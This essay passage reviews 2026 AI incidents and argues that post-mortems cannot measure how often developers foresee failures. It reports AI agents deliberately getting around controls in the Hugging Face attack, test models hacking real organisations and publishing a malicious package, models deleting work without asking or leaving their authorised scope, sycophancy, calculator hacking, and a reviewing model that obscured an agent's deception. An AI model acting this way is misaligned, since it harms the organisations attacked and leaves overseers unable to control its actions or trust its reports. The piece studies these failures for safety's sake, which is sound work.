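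The investigators read the transcripts with help from AI agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that in one case the model failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

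### Real targets in simulated tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

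Anthropic had foreseen the risk of letting such agents reach real targets, since it meant to keep them offline. The configuration error defeated that plan. Telling the models that they had no internet access may have made the failure worse, because an agent has less reason to hold back if it believes every computer it can reach is part of an exercise.

This differs from the Hugging Face case, where the agents deliberately got around the controls and some recognised that the attack was outside their task. Preventing another such attack requires stronger controls and better-behaved agents. The first precaution against Anthropic's problem is much simpler. Before starting a test, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

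OpenAI's models were involved in a very similar incident at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. According to OpenAI, Irregular told it on 29 July that a configuration error had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. In one test, the name of the fictional target happened to match a real internet domain. It would have been easy to list such a match as a possible failure and to check every invented name before using it.

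The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These reports don't show that anyone at Anthropic had a specific warning about the configuration error, but the general danger was known across the industry, so this was a failure of safeguards against a known risk.

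### Failures caught before release

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had deleted work without asking. This time OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted on it.

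That is a success for testing, but not necessarily for prediction. There was no public version, so nobody can check how accurately the tests predicted the model's behavior in public use. The model might have caused serious harm or only occasional nuisances. OpenAI's decision was sensible either way if the possible harm was large enough.

OpenAI had also published six reports on misalignment on 16 September, covering failures it had caught before release. Reports like these cover some of what post-mortems usually leave out, but only what a company chooses to disclose. A company may also notice a failure and not remove it. Calculator hacking, for instance, was already on OpenAI's list when it released GPT-5.4.

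### Why post-mortems can't give a success rate

The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Had the makers written it down? | Was there a warning? | Who noticed first? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | The design didn't cover it | Earlier incidents suggested that cars could miss hazards | Nobody did before the crash | A gap in the design; the human operator also failed to intervene |
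| GPT-4o, 2025 | Staff had discussed sycophancy, but no release test tracked it | Some testers felt the model was off | Users | OpenAI overruled a vague warning |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI had described similar cheating in 2024 | Yes, from May onwards | OpenAI saw the early signs; Hugging Face saw the break-in | Staff overruled a warning, and safeguards failed |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | The plan to keep agents offline implies that it had | Other agents had already misbehaved in tests | Anthropic disclosed it, months after the earliest test | A configuration error disabled the safeguard |
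| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI had described similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal tests | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the release |

It's tempting to count the rows and conclude that developers usually foresee the kind of failure and then handle it badly. The cases do show that this can happen. But they can't show how often, because a failure that a team foresees and prevents normally leaves no post-mortem. Suppose two teams each build a system that could fail in 100 serious ways:

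| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and prevented | 85 | 10 |
| Foreseen, but happened anyway | 5 | 30 |
| Not foreseen, and happened | 10 | 60 |
| Share of post-mortems about unforeseen failures | 10 of 15 (67%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Share of all possible failures that the team foresaw | 90% | 40% |

Someone who read every post-mortem would find the same proportion of unforeseen failures at both companies, although Team A foresaw more than twice as many failures. Team B has six times as many post-mortems, but that might only mean its product is larger or riskier. In practice, readers see only a few of the post-mortems, usually those about deaths, famous companies or faults that millions of people noticed.

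Warnings are hard to count for a similar reason. After a failure, investigators can search old messages and alerts for anything that pointed towards it, and in a large organisation they will often find something. They rarely search as hard through the records of a month when nothing went wrong. If 200 similar alerts led to one disaster, each alert was weak evidence of danger, however obvious the important one looks later. A company might still want to investigate every alert if one disaster would be much worse than 199 false alarms.

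The findings also depend on who writes the report. The NTSB didn't build or operate Uber's car, whereas the accounts of the GPT-4o update and of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI. A company knows far more about its own decisions than an outsider, but it has an interest in making a failure look surprising or in emphasising causes it has already fixed. Legal risk adds to that interest. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the company published its report, and the outside experts who helped investigate the attack worked for the company's lawyers.

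Early accounts can also contain honest mistakes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how later edits to the public accounts softened a claim about the answer keys and clarified which incidents were separate. He argues that such corrections are good as long as they are dated and explained. The original version is also worth keeping for anyone studying foresight, because it shows what the investigators believed before they settled on an account.

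METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A log that included false alarms and near misses would show how often a given kind of warning is followed by a real failure. It would still omit failures that a designer prevented by choosing a safer design, unless the designer had recorded them.
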